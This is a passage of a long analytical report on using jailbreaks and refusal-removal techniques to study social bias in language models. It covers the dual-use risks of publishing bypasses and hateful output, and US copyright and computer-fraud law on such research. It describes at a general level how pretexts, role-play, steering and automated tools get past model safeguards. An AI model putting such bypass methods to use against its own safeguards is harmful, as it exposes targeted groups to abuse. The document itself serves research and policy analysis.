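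The figure of 53 is less impressive than it sounds. The paper required a result on only one of the nine models, although Guo told Penn State that reproducible requests "yielded similar responses across LLMs". For 35 of the requests, the researchers had each model choose between two options 20 times, and counted a request as reproducible if any model chose the same option more than 70% of the time. A model choosing at random would do that about 4% of the time, and at least one of nine such models would do it about 32% of the time.

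The rule for the other 31 requests was even looser, because it required only one answer that a judge model labelled as biased. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of fair answers, it would have an 84% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 180 fair answers.

The average results are more convincing. The judge flagged between 17% and 29% of each model's answers to the 31 written tasks, far more than occasional mistakes would produce. On the two-option questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash's preferred option led by 74 percentage points on average. Llama 2's led by about 1 point, but that doesn't prove it was fair, because the researchers swapped the order of the options, so a model that always picked the first one would score 0.

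The contest shows that people can find bias without expert methods, but not that they find as much as experts do. Guo and colleagues compared a list of the participants' strategies with a list of expert techniques and noted which appeared on both. They didn't run the expert techniques on the same models or compare success rates, so the paper doesn't establish Penn State's claim that ordinary people's methods were "just as effective" as those of experts.

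Some of the participants were also bypassing safeguards in a mild way. Some of their strategies, including role-play and false pretexts, overlap with expert jailbreaks, and one participant described using a pretext to get past a model's content filter. The word association test is also hard to classify. In their preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues say they designed it "to bypass explicit forms of LLM alignment". The most useful distinction is whether the model produces something its safeguards exist to prevent. Abuse obtained under a false pretext qualifies, ten love stories about straight couples clearly don't, and a list that pairs "black" with every unpleasant word falls somewhere in between.

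### Tests by providers and tests of political bias

A provider can run all of these tests on its own models, including closed ones, and compare versions from before and after safety training. It can also look at probabilities and internal activity that outsiders can't see. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, often couldn't get the probabilities they needed from GPT-4 because of OpenAI's restrictions. Providers' employees do sometimes publish unflattering results. Marks, who works at Anthropic, reported with Karvonen that an Anthropic model favoured Black and female applicants by 10 or 11 points in one scenario. Outsiders can do the same work on open-weight models, as Abdullah and Orji did.

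A bypass is probably least useful for studying political bias. Few of the invalid answers in Röttger and colleagues' study of a political questionnaire were refusals, so a bypass could have recovered little. Researchers can make the same request about politicians from each party and compare the answers, much as they swap names on a résumé. Some Bias-a-Thon participants did this by asking for details of false statements by Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

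Guo and colleagues report a bias in favour of Democrats, including a preference for a Democratic candidate over a Republican one. This is weak evidence about current models because the newest model in their retest dates from July 2024 and the participants chose requests they expected to produce bias. A fair estimate would need raters from both parties and many issues selected in advance.

### What these methods cannot reach

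None of these tests shows what a model would write about different groups if someone got past its refusals. Suppose a model refuses every ordinary request for hostile text about Jews, Muslims and disabled people. Neither a dialect test nor a hiring test can show which group would get the worst abuse if the safeguards failed. This matters to a provider deciding where to strengthen its safeguards, and to anyone reusing an open-weight model without them.

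If the provider has released the version of a model from before safety training, researchers can test it for bias without a bypass. But safety training might have changed the model's associations as well as its refusals, so these tests can only partly show which biases remain in the later version. Finding out how well the safeguards resist attack still requires attacking them.

Bypassing safeguards may also miss some biases. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that models can develop new biases as they try out different choices. If a hiring tool comes to prefer one group because of early results with a few applicants, testing the model beforehand would not reveal that preference, with or without safeguards.

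### A study that could settle the matter

Researchers could test the claim that they need to bypass safeguards. If a bypass reveals a model's real bias, the results should predict how that model treats people in ordinary tasks better than methods that leave the safeguards in place. Bai and colleagues come closest to such a study, but they didn't include a bypassed model. They cite Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who found that bias measured inside language models did not correlate with bias in the models' applications, so the prediction may not hold.

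The study would need perhaps 30 open-weight models. For each model and each pair of groups, researchers would measure bias with indirect tests, such as word associations and simple name swaps, and with several bypasses, because CoBia showed how much the choice of bypass can change a score. They would use a reference group throughout to separate bias from compliance.

A different team, without access to those scores, would then measure disparities in realistic tasks such as screening job applicants, answering tenants and giving medical advice. The tasks would run in new conversations, which avoids the problem with putting both tests in one request. The researchers would fit three formulas to 20 of the models:

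disparity = *a* + *b* × indirect score

disparity = *a* + *c* × bypass score

disparity = *a* + *b* × indirect score + *c* × bypass score

They would estimate *a*, *b* and *c* separately for each formula and use the results to predict the disparities in the other ten models. If the first formula were wrong by 3 percentage points on average and the second by 4, the indirect tests alone would predict the disparities better than the bypass alone. The bypass would still add information that the indirect tests missed if the third formula were wrong by only 1.5 points, but it would add almost nothing if that formula were wrong by 2.9 points.

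The scores and disparities must show which group a model favours, so that favouring Black applicants doesn't count the same as favouring white applicants. The ten test models should also come from different families than the first 20, because closely related models are likely to share biases.

The main practical difficulty would be measuring differences precisely. If a model accepts about half of all applicants, measuring the gap between two separate groups with a standard error of 1 percentage point requires about 5,000 applications per group. Using identical applications with different names would reduce that number, but the study would still be large. And if nearly all the models treated the groups equally in ordinary tasks, as in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, there would be few differences for any method to predict.

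Bypass scores might predict which groups a model will insult when its safeguards weaken, even if they don't predict its hiring decisions. The researchers should therefore also train copies of the models further on harmless material, as companies do, and count the hostile answers they give about each group in response to ordinary requests. If the bypass scores predicted those answers better than the indirect tests did, that alone would be a good reason to use a bypass before releasing an open-weight model.

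## How far bias research helps people misuse models

A bypass may be the best way to answer a question about bias and still be risky to publish. A study can release the method that got past the safeguards, the hateful answers the model wrote, and the finding about how the model treats different groups. Each of these could help different people, depending on their goals and what they can already do.

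Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, define dual use in language research as the malicious reuse of work developed without harmful intent. They exclude both accidental side effects, such as a translation program that handles one gender worse than another, and projects whose main purpose is harmful. Using a bias researcher's jailbreak to write abuse clearly fits the definition.

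In a 2022 survey, people in the field rated how open their own tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Work on ethics averaged 4.1, the second highest of 11 areas, while text generation averaged 3.8. Only 48 people completed the survey, so the ranking is uncertain, but the respondents who study harm evidently weren't reassured by their good intentions. About 77% of respondents called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, yet 31.8% took no steps to prevent it.

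### What an abuser learns from a finding

The finding is usually the safest part of a study to publish. For example, someone who wants to abuse people with mental disabilities could learn from Brito and colleagues' results that Qwen 3 32B will probably cooperate, but they could learn the same by trying once or twice, since more than nine in ten such attempts succeeded. The developer, disability organisations and companies considering the model have much more to gain, because they would otherwise have to run thousands of tests to notice the difference.

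A finding can also do harm if people misreport it. Someone who already believes a stereotype could present a bypassed model's answers as what AI "really thinks" when uncensored. Papers that describe every hostile answer as hidden bias make this easier, which is one more reason to say exactly what a model did and under what conditions.

A finding about bias sometimes also shows people how to misuse a model. Lee and Seong found that models of 2024 answered harmful requests more often for some social groups than for others. Someone seeking harmful answers could use that result to choose which group to impersonate. Even if researchers withhold the exact requests, reporting the bias still reveals part of the method.

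### Whether the methods work for other harms

A bypass that only produces insults is less dangerous than one that also produces malware or advice on fraud. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, was deciding whether she could consider research on bias together with research on other undesirable output. She observed that researchers' techniques "did not vary meaningfully based on the research goal".

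Her evidence for that observation was thin. She cited one study, *Do Anything Now* (2023), which tried jailbreaks on 13 kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech, malware, fraud and financial advice. The study applied general-purpose jailbreaks to all of them, so the techniques didn't vary with the goal. It shows that researchers can use general methods to study hate speech, but not that a method invented to study bias would help someone write malware.

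Dutta and colleagues adapted the bypass in their Llama 3 audit from a public bug report about a safety filter made by Meta. One of them had led that report, and anyone who wanted to use the weakness for fraud could have started from it. The audit added evidence that a similar approach made Llama 3 itself more likely to produce harmful text, and demonstrated how to use that approach for abuse.

Bias researchers' methods also differ in how likely they are to work on other subjects. Asking a model to make an insult harsher helps someone who wants harsher insults, but not someone who wants a working computer virus. The CoBia conversations were built around claims about social groups, so those experiments don't show whether similar conversations would draw out other kinds of harmful text. Reducing refusals inside an open-weight model, as Himelstein and colleagues did, seems the most likely to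 work on other subjects, because a model's refusals on different subjects may share some internal activity. Others already use a related technique to permanently alter models so that they rarely refuse anything.

Before they publish, researchers could measure whether a bypass designed to study bias also works on other harmful requests. If it raised a model's compliance with hateful requests from 5% to 60%, but its compliance with requests for help with fraud only from 3% to 4%, the method would mainly endanger the groups it was designed to study. If compliance with the fraud requests also rose to 60%, the researchers would have found a general bypass and should treat it as one. Testing the fraud requests would itself produce harmful material, so it makes sense to run that test with the provider or to score only whether the model begins to comply.

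### Twenty thousand hateful answers

Dutta and colleagues released 20,000 answers from the jailbroken Llama 3 and, as controls, another 20,000 from Llama models without the jailbreak. Other researchers can use this data to check the labels that GPT-4o assigned, apply a different definition of violent text, or compare the groups with one another, without running the bypass again.

Developers could use the answers to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as hateful and acceptable. A thousand examples per group is a reasonable start, but the jailbroken answers all come from one model and from nearly identical requests. A classifier trained on them alone might learn to recognise patterns specific to Llama 3's writing and miss abuse written by a person or another model. The controls add only a little variety.

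Somebody who wants to harass a group could also copy abuse straight from the same files, without knowing anything about language models. About 13,200 of the 20,000 jailbroken answers refer to physical violence, if GPT-4o labelled them correctly. Because the answers are worded differently, a website may find them harder to block than a single repeated message. A person with more skill could train a model on them to write more abuse.

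Withholding only the jailbroken half would have achieved little, because the controls contain plenty of violent text too.

Anyone with Llama 3 and the published method can generate similar answers, which reduces both the risk the files add and their benefit to other researchers. The files make the most difference to people who can't run the experiment themselves, including social scientists without access to suitable computers and people looking for something nasty to post.

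Many researchers release much less. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that the studies it considered used disclaimers, showed a few examples, shortened or redacted harmful text, or published none of the models' output. A disclaimer does nothing to prevent misuse, but the other measures limit how much abusive text a study circulates. For the Llama 3 audit, publishing the labels and the counts for each group would have been enough for most comparisons other researchers might want to make, and the full text could have been available on request to those who needed to check the labels. Kaffee and colleagues point out that restricting access can also shut out people with legitimate purposes, but that seems less harmful than leaving thousands of violent messages where anyone can download them.

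### The argument that publication adds little

Researchers often defend publishing a bypass by saying that abusers already have plenty of others, and there's a lot of truth in this. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes a public website that collected jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024 and ranked them by users' votes. *Do Anything Now* found that jailbreaks tended to appear first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and to reach websites an average of 23 days later. Hobbyists were finding, testing and improving these methods without waiting for academic papers.

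A person who wants hateful text can also avoid safeguards by downloading an open-weight model that someone else has altered. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. The total is about 179 million, although one person or program can download a model many times and a few popular models account for a large share. The site had flagged only 16.52% of the altered models as unsuitable for some audiences.

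10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) used a different search and found 3,471 altered models published between January 2024 and March 2026, not counting repackaged copies. Other users had repackaged these models an average of 2.4 times each, often in forms that run on an ordinary computer, so deleting an original doesn't remove its copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise says that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release.

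Open models are also good enough to produce abusive text. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That gap might matter to a hacker, but someone who wants to insult immigrants gains very little from a more capable model, since people were already getting vicious text out of models in 2023.

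A published jailbreak for a closed chatbot probably adds almost nothing to the abuse that a determined person with some technical skill can already generate with an altered model. This is less true for everyone else, because downloading a model, though easy for a programmer, is more trouble than typing into a chatbot already on one's phone. A schoolboy who would never install an altered model might paste in a jailbreak from a news story about a research paper.

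Not all the methods are public. *Do Anything Now* reports that some Discord users asked others not to spread their jailbreaks to public platforms, to avoid detection. A researcher who independently discovered and published the same method would give it to many more people. But these users evidently thought publicity would get their jailbreaks blocked, which suggests that exposure can hurt abusers as well as help them.

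A general description of an attack is also less useful to abusers than its exact wording. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of whether safeguards weaken over a long conversation, describes its successful approaches in broad terms but withholds the exact wording, because publishing it could help abusers without adding much to the research. Its reason for not notifying the companies was that the general approaches were already well known. But if the exact wording is useful enough to keep from abusers, the companies could probably have used it to test their defences.

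How much a published bypass helps an abuser also depends on what it would cost to find. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably getting past safeguards against the most dangerous requests differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Publishing a bypass for the weakest of these would save an abuser very little, while publishing one for the strongest would give away something most people couldn't afford to find. Bias researchers who need a new bypass for the latest closed models are more likely to be publishing an expensive one.

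### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied with arguments from computer security, where researchers normally publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that those arguments don't automatically apply to AI.

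In their framework, publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge and wouldn't otherwise have obtained it. The people who gain most are therefore those between experts, who could have found the method themselves, and people with no skill, who can't apply it. Who falls in that range depends on what is published. A scientific insight mainly helps skilled people who hadn't quite reached it on their own, whereas working code and easy tools help people with much less skill.

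Publication helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, if it leads more people to work on a solution, and if an effective solution exists and can reach the places that need it. Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of replacing the locks.

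A bypass of a hosted chatbot is more like the software flaw, because the provider can change the model or its filters for all users at once. A bypass of an open-weight model is more like the master key, because people who have the old version can keep using it even if the developer improves the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about AI research had more to do with harms that exploit ordinary social life, such as criminals imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone. A software patch can't stop people from trusting a familiar voice or from being hurt by abuse.

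Detection only partly protects against misuse. Grover's developers used its detection system to filter out the fake news articles it recognised among those the model wrote, and the remaining articles were harder to detect. Someone with free access to a hate-speech classifier could likewise keep only the messages it missed. So if researchers use released answers to build a classifier for defence, releasing that classifier can also help attackers.

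For bias research, this framework favours publishing the finding and being careful about releasing the method and the model's answers. A developer who wants to make hiring fairer needs to know which groups the model disadvantages and on which tasks. The developer also needs the method to reproduce the problem, but the public doesn't. An abuser needs the method or the answers and can do very little with the average disparity. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out benefits of publication other than security, such as scientific progress, so a study could still be worth publishing in full even if it slightly favours attackers.

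Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument that publishing does no harm if another team will soon publish the same thing. If 20 teams reason this way, abusers get 20 papers and no team feels responsible. They suggest that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They accept that published knowledge matters less if attackers would have found it themselves or learned it from one another. The evidence from forums is therefore a reason to publish a familiar jailbreak, but the likelihood of a rival paper is not.

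The spread of altered open-weight models illustrates the difference between a research finding and a ready-made tool. 10a Labs traces the leading technique for removing refusals to 2024 research, which had nothing to do with bias. Using the technique required a working knowledge of how models work internally. After a developer released a program in late 2025 that automated the process, the average number of altered models produced each month rose from about 89 to about 338, and the number of people producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

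The program produced just over half of the new models. The other 150 or so a month are still well above 89, so the program doesn't account for the whole increase, and output had probably been growing already. But the research paper had been public for well over a year before the jump, so turning the published technique into a simple tool seems to have mattered a great deal.

### A worked estimate

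The added risk from publishing a bypass depends on how many people try it, how much it helps them and how long it keeps working. As a simple formula,

extra harmful outputs = attempts per week × rise in success rate × weeks

Suppose people make 1,000 abusive attempts a week on a hosted model, and publication raises their success rate by 5 percentage points. That adds 50 harmful outputs a week. The total stops at 200 if the provider fixes the weakness after four weeks, but keeps growing if it doesn't.

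Here are the running totals for several versions of this invented example:

| What the provider does | After 4 weeks | After 12 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fixes it | 200 | 600 | 2,600 |
| Fixes it completely after 4 weeks | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Removes 80% of the effect after 4 weeks | 200 | 280 | 680 |
| Fixes it after 4 weeks, also stopping 30 a week from earlier secret use | 200 | −40 | −1,240 |

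The last row covers the case where some abusers already knew the method and the provider would never have fixed it without the publication. In that case, publication has done more good than harm by about seven weeks after the fix. But if the provider would have acted just as quickly on a private report, the researchers could have stopped the secret use without causing the first 200 outputs.

The estimate could be too low, because a paper that attracts attention may increase the number of attempts as well as their success rate. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,200 a week and the success rate rises from 20% to 25%, harmful outputs rise from 200 a week to 300, which is twice the increase in the original example.

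It could also be too high. If 40 of the 50 extra outputs went to people who would otherwise have used an altered open-weight model, publication added only ten a week to the world's total. Outputs also aren't the same as harms, since fifty insults that users read and delete do less damage than one sent to its target. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a small study of three open-weight models, warns that a high success score "is not evidence of realized harm".

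The total depends most on how long a fix takes, and the evidence on that is poor. Google's response to the PaLM 2 audit is a single case, so it can't establish how quickly providers normally act. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that a publicly known weakness of one DeepSeek model still worked on its successor. Assuming that publicity will bring a fix within four weeks is optimistic, and for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, the first row of the table is the realistic one.

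Providers also can't be expected to fix weaknesses they haven't heard about. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 17% of them, the researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of those papers mentioned reporting the bypass to the provider. Some researchers may have reported it without saying so. These papers weren't about bias, but bias researchers who borrow jailbreaks have the same excuse for not reporting them, which is that they didn't invent the method.

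### Whether anyone has misused bias research

There is no documented case of someone misusing a model with a method or answers taken from a published bias study. The nearest cases involve jailbreaks of unknown origin or general research on safeguards.

The clearest example is the technique for removing refusals. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a program that automates the technique. This connects published research to a would-be criminal, although the report doesn't say whether the calls happened. It describes the overall evidence of misuse as anecdotal and also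 mentions legitimate uses, such as cybersecurity research and simulations of possible terrorist attacks.

10a Labs studied 1,643 applications built with altered models and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or malware. The other 75% could serve good or bad ends. The largest category was general-purpose chatbots, at 37%. These could write hate speech, but the study doesn't estimate how often they do. It counted published applications, so it can't show how many people used them or what harm resulted.

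Attackers sometimes copy public jailbreaks for closed models. Computer Weekly reported that Google's threat analysts had seen a "handful" of low-effort attempts to use them on Gemini, for example to get help with malware. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, which covers the same January 2025 research, says that state-backed groups from more than 20 countries had misused Gemini but had failed to find new techniques. In a later summary, Google describes attackers inventing pretexts and shopping for AI tools on underground markets. None of these reports suggests that academic papers are an important source for attackers. But Google was looking for spies and criminals, and other people are more likely to borrow from a bias study.

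The lack of a documented case is only weak reassurance, because misuse could be happening without leaving evidence connecting it to a study. Someone who posts machine-written abuse about Muslims has no reason to name the paper that helped them, and the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own computers.

Providers of hosted models could learn much more by searching their logs for a bypass published in a bias study and comparing its use in the weeks before and after publication. Tracking a familiar jailbreak unconnected to the study would control for any general rise in abuse. If use of the published method jumped from 10 attempts a week to 500 while use of the familiar one stayed flat, the paper would be the likely cause. If neither changed, researchers would have better evidence than they do now that publication adds little to misuse.

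## What the law and company terms allow

Two federal laws matter most for researchers in the United States who want to bypass a model's safeguards. One protects the digital locks on copyrighted works, and the other punishes unauthorised access to computers. Typing a jailbreak into a chatbot probably breaks neither, although no court has settled the question. It usually breaks the company's terms, and the company can close the researcher's account.

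### The petition for a copyright exemption

Congress passed section 1201 of the copyright code in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, largely out of fear of digital piracy. With some exceptions, it bans people from getting around the technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. Someone can violate section 1201 by breaking a digital lock even if they then use the work legally. Violations can lead to lawsuits and sometimes to prosecution.

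Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights. The Register must first consult the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) sets out the standard of proof, which is that the ban must be "more likely than not" to hamper lawful uses over the next three years. People asking for an exemption must therefore show that section 1201 is the obstacle to their research, not just that the research is worthwhile.

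In 2023, Jonathan Weiss asked for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He wanted researchers to be able to share their techniques, with measures to prevent misuse. He didn't propose any legal wording, file an opening comment or take part in the hearings, so other people made most of the case.

HackerOne, OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council also argued for a much broader exemption that would cover other harmful output, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. They first called this work "alignment" research, then switched to "trustworthiness" research at the suggestion of a group of academics, who considered that term more common and broader. Some of them wanted the exemption to cover every kind of AI system.

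The request had support within the government. NTIA's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024) quotes an April 2024 letter from the Justice Department's computer crime and intellectual property section, which said that good-faith research on bias could serve a "similar, critical, role" to computer security research. The section recommended that the Copyright Office clarify its existing exemption for security research and consider how best to cover research on bias. Senator Mark Warner also strongly supported AI research beyond security in a May letter.

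The opponents included trade associations for the film, music, video game, news publishing and app industries, and the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They complained that the exemption had almost no limits. For example, manufacturers were adding AI to televisions and disc players, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the copy protection on films. They also argued that Congress and regulators were still working out how to govern AI, and that a copyright proceeding was the wrong place to make new law.

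The opponents' best argument was that nobody had identified a technical lock on a copyrighted work. The researchers had described account requirements, limits on the number of requests, and models that refused to answer. The opponents replied that these either didn't control access to such a work or were matters of contract, which the Copyright Office had no power to change.

### Why the Register recommended denial

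In October 2024, the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended denying the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office had already narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host online. Supporters had cited research on open-weight models but gave no example of section 1201 hindering it. One paper they relied on said that researchers favoured Meta's open models because nobody could close their accounts for testing them.

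Perlmutter then accepted much of the supporters' case. She called the research socially important and found that it probably didn't infringe copyright. She thought that even if it involved some copying, all four factors courts use to decide whether copying is fair would favour the researchers. But she concluded that section 1201 probably didn't apply to what they were doing, so an exemption wouldn't help them.

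Perlmutter's reasoning depends on what counts as controlling access. Under section 1201, a measure controls access if people ordinarily need to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, to get at the work. A password system clearly qualifies, and hacking into one could violate section 1201. The researchers, however, were logging in with valid accounts and then breaking the rules. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials without permission isn't circumvention. Perlmutter applied the same reasoning to researchers who open a new account after a ban, but added that she wasn't approving of the practice.

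She also thought the law did not cover limits on the number of requests, because they require users to wait rather than to supply anything. Some of the supposed circumvention was software that spaced out requests to stay within the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do this.

For bias research, the most important part is Perlmutter's discussion of filters on input and output, hidden instructions that guide a model's behaviour, and training that makes harmful answers less likely. None of these safeguards requires a user to supply a key. An almost endless variety of ordinary requests will get through, and the user already has access to the service. As far as she could tell, the service also processes a jailbreak like any other request. A jailbreak may defeat a safeguard's purpose without disabling the technology itself.

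She also doubted that section 1201 applies to people who weaken a model's safeguards by training it further. The supporters had cited research showing that training a model on harmless material can do this by accident, and it would be odd to call a safeguard an effective lock if people can break it without trying.

Perlmutter didn't analyse changes to the internal activity of an open-weight model, such as the steering that Himelstein and colleagues used. But her reasoning suggests that section 1201 would be even less of a problem for such changes, because someone who has lawfully downloaded a model's parameters already has the work, and there is usually no access control left to break.

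### The evidence that the law deters research

The supporters said fear of section 1201 was discouraging research, but had few examples. One was a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts got the researchers' accounts suspended. Another was an investigation of how the image generator Midjourney reproduced copyrighted characters and scenes. Midjourney banned one of the investigators twice. He opened two more accounts and finished the work, but Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees.

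Perlmutter accepted that these examples showed companies obstructing research, but neither showed that section 1201 was involved. She also pointed to several studies in which researchers had jailbroken ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

Completed studies are poor evidence about deterrence, because researchers who gave up have nothing to publish. Still, the supporters included academics from several leading universities and an organisation devoted to protecting such research. If section 1201 had stopped many projects, they should have been able to describe at least one.

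Perlmutter reasoned that granting the exemption might imply that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law, when they probably weren't. That could have left researchers studying other problems with chatbots worse off.

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the office's general counsel, as saying that the denial of the exemption wasn't "a statement by us regarding the underlying policy" and that the research fell outside section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* describes the reasoning as "actually good news", because the office had said that common research techniques alone don't violate the law.

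That is a fair reading, but it protects researchers less than an exemption would have. Perlmutter described the evidence as thin and often wrote that conduct was "unlikely" to violate section 1201. Her analysis is useful to anyone defending a lawsuit, but a judge could disagree with it. An exemption would have been a binding regulation, although only for three years.

A temporary exemption would have covered only the act of circumvention. Section 1201 separately restricts supplying other people with tools for circumvention, and a temporary exemption can't remove that restriction. This matters because Weiss wanted researchers to share their techniques.

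### Where NTIA disagreed

NTIA had advised Perlmutter to grant the exemption if she found that section 1201 applied to any of the research. If she didn't, it wanted her to say so clearly, because uncertainty was itself a burden on researchers. She largely followed the second piece of advice. The two offices agreed on most of the conduct at issue:

| What the researcher does | The Register's view | NTIA's view |
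|---|---|---|
| Breaks the terms while using a valid account | Not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Not circumvention | Not circumvention |
| Avoids a limit on requests | Probably not circumvention | Probably not circumvention |
| Uses a jailbreak | Probably not circumvention | Sometimes circumvention |

NTIA warned that a broader reading of section 1201 would turn everyday disputes between websites and their users into section 1201 cases, and possibly crimes. Under that reading, anyone who opened a new account after an online service suspended their old one might be breaking federal law.

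NTIA's example of a jailbreak involved a chatbot's hidden instructions. A company may write these instructions, own the copyright in them, and train the model not to reveal them. NTIA argued that a researcher who uses a jailbreak to read them bypasses a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work.

The argument is reasonable, but it has little to do with most bias studies. When researchers get a model to write a stereotype about immigrants, it produces new text, so they haven't gained access to a locked copyrighted work. A study that extracted a company's hidden instructions to find out what they included about race would be closer to NTIA's example, and the researchers should be more careful.

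The offices also disagreed about deterrence. NTIA gave more weight to the academics' account of their experience and to an open letter in which more than 350 signatories said that fear of suspension and legal reprisal was discouraging independent tests. It also rejected the argument that company terms were the only obstacle, reasoning that a researcher might be willing to risk a breach of contract but not the much larger penalties under section 1201. That is true, but it matters only if the researcher has good reason to think that section 1201 applies.

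As a fallback, NTIA suggested reading the existing exemption for security research to cover some work on bias. The exemption protects good-faith testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and NTIA thought that a biased answer might qualify as one. Perlmutter declined because nobody had asked her to expand the exemption through the proper procedure, and she wasn't sure that the evidence would have justified it. The exemption also applies only to equipment that researchers have lawfully acquired or have the owner's permission to test, so it wouldn't help people who test a company's chatbot without permission.

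She had "significant reservations" about dropping that condition. An exemption for unauthorised tests on other people's computers could invite abuse, and she worried that the cost of answering large numbers of requests could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. A typical bias study sends a few thousand short requests, which cost little to answer, and researchers who use a paid endpoint cover that cost themselves.

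### The 2026–27 proceeding

Perlmutter invited the supporters to come back with better evidence and suggested that Congress might want to act. The supporters could next apply when the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened its tenth rulemaking on 9 June 2026, with petitions due by 24 August.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* reports that a notice of 28 October sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes. Supporters' evidence is due on 7 December 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

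It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, mentions only six of them, on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of those six would help people who test chatbots for bias.

The office does plan to renew the exemptions for good-faith security research and for academics at nonprofit institutions who break digital locks to analyse large collections of texts and films. Gayed quotes the office as confirming that such analysis can include compiling data to train AI models. That could help someone build a model to study where bias comes from, but it doesn't protect anyone testing a company's existing model.

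A new petition on bias would face the same problem as Weiss's unless its supporters could show that section 1201 now affects their work. The most obvious evidence would be a company's threat to sue a researcher under section 1201 for jailbreaking its chatbot. Such a threat would also give supporters a reason to ask for an exemption even if they agreed with Perlmutter's interpretation.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

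The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access and obtain information. Companies can also sue under it in some circumstances. An exemption from section 1201 would not be a defence under the Act, and NTIA stated this explicitly in its proposed wording.

For researchers, the biggest question has been whether breaking a website's terms counts as exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because it covers people who obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse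 access they already have.

The Court reasoned in part that a broader reading would make criminals of "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens". Many websites grant access only to people who agree to their terms, so under that reading any breach of those terms might become a federal crime.

This is reassuring for someone who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account, because they are allowed to use the service. But the Court expressly left open whether limits on access must be technological or can also come from contracts and policies, so a company could argue that its terms put some output off limits. It could make a stronger argument against someone it has already banned, because that person no longer has permission to use the service. Opening another account after a ban may therefore be riskier under this law than under section 1201.

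In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to give employment websites false information, in breach of the sites' terms, to find out whether the sites discriminated by race and gender. A federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites", so the planned research wasn't a crime under the Act.

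The case supports audits that use fictional job applicants, such as the name-swapping tests described earlier, more directly than it supports jailbreaks, because the researchers planned to lie to the websites but not to get past any technical safeguard. A district court's decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the Supreme Court's reasoning a year later supported a similar conclusion.

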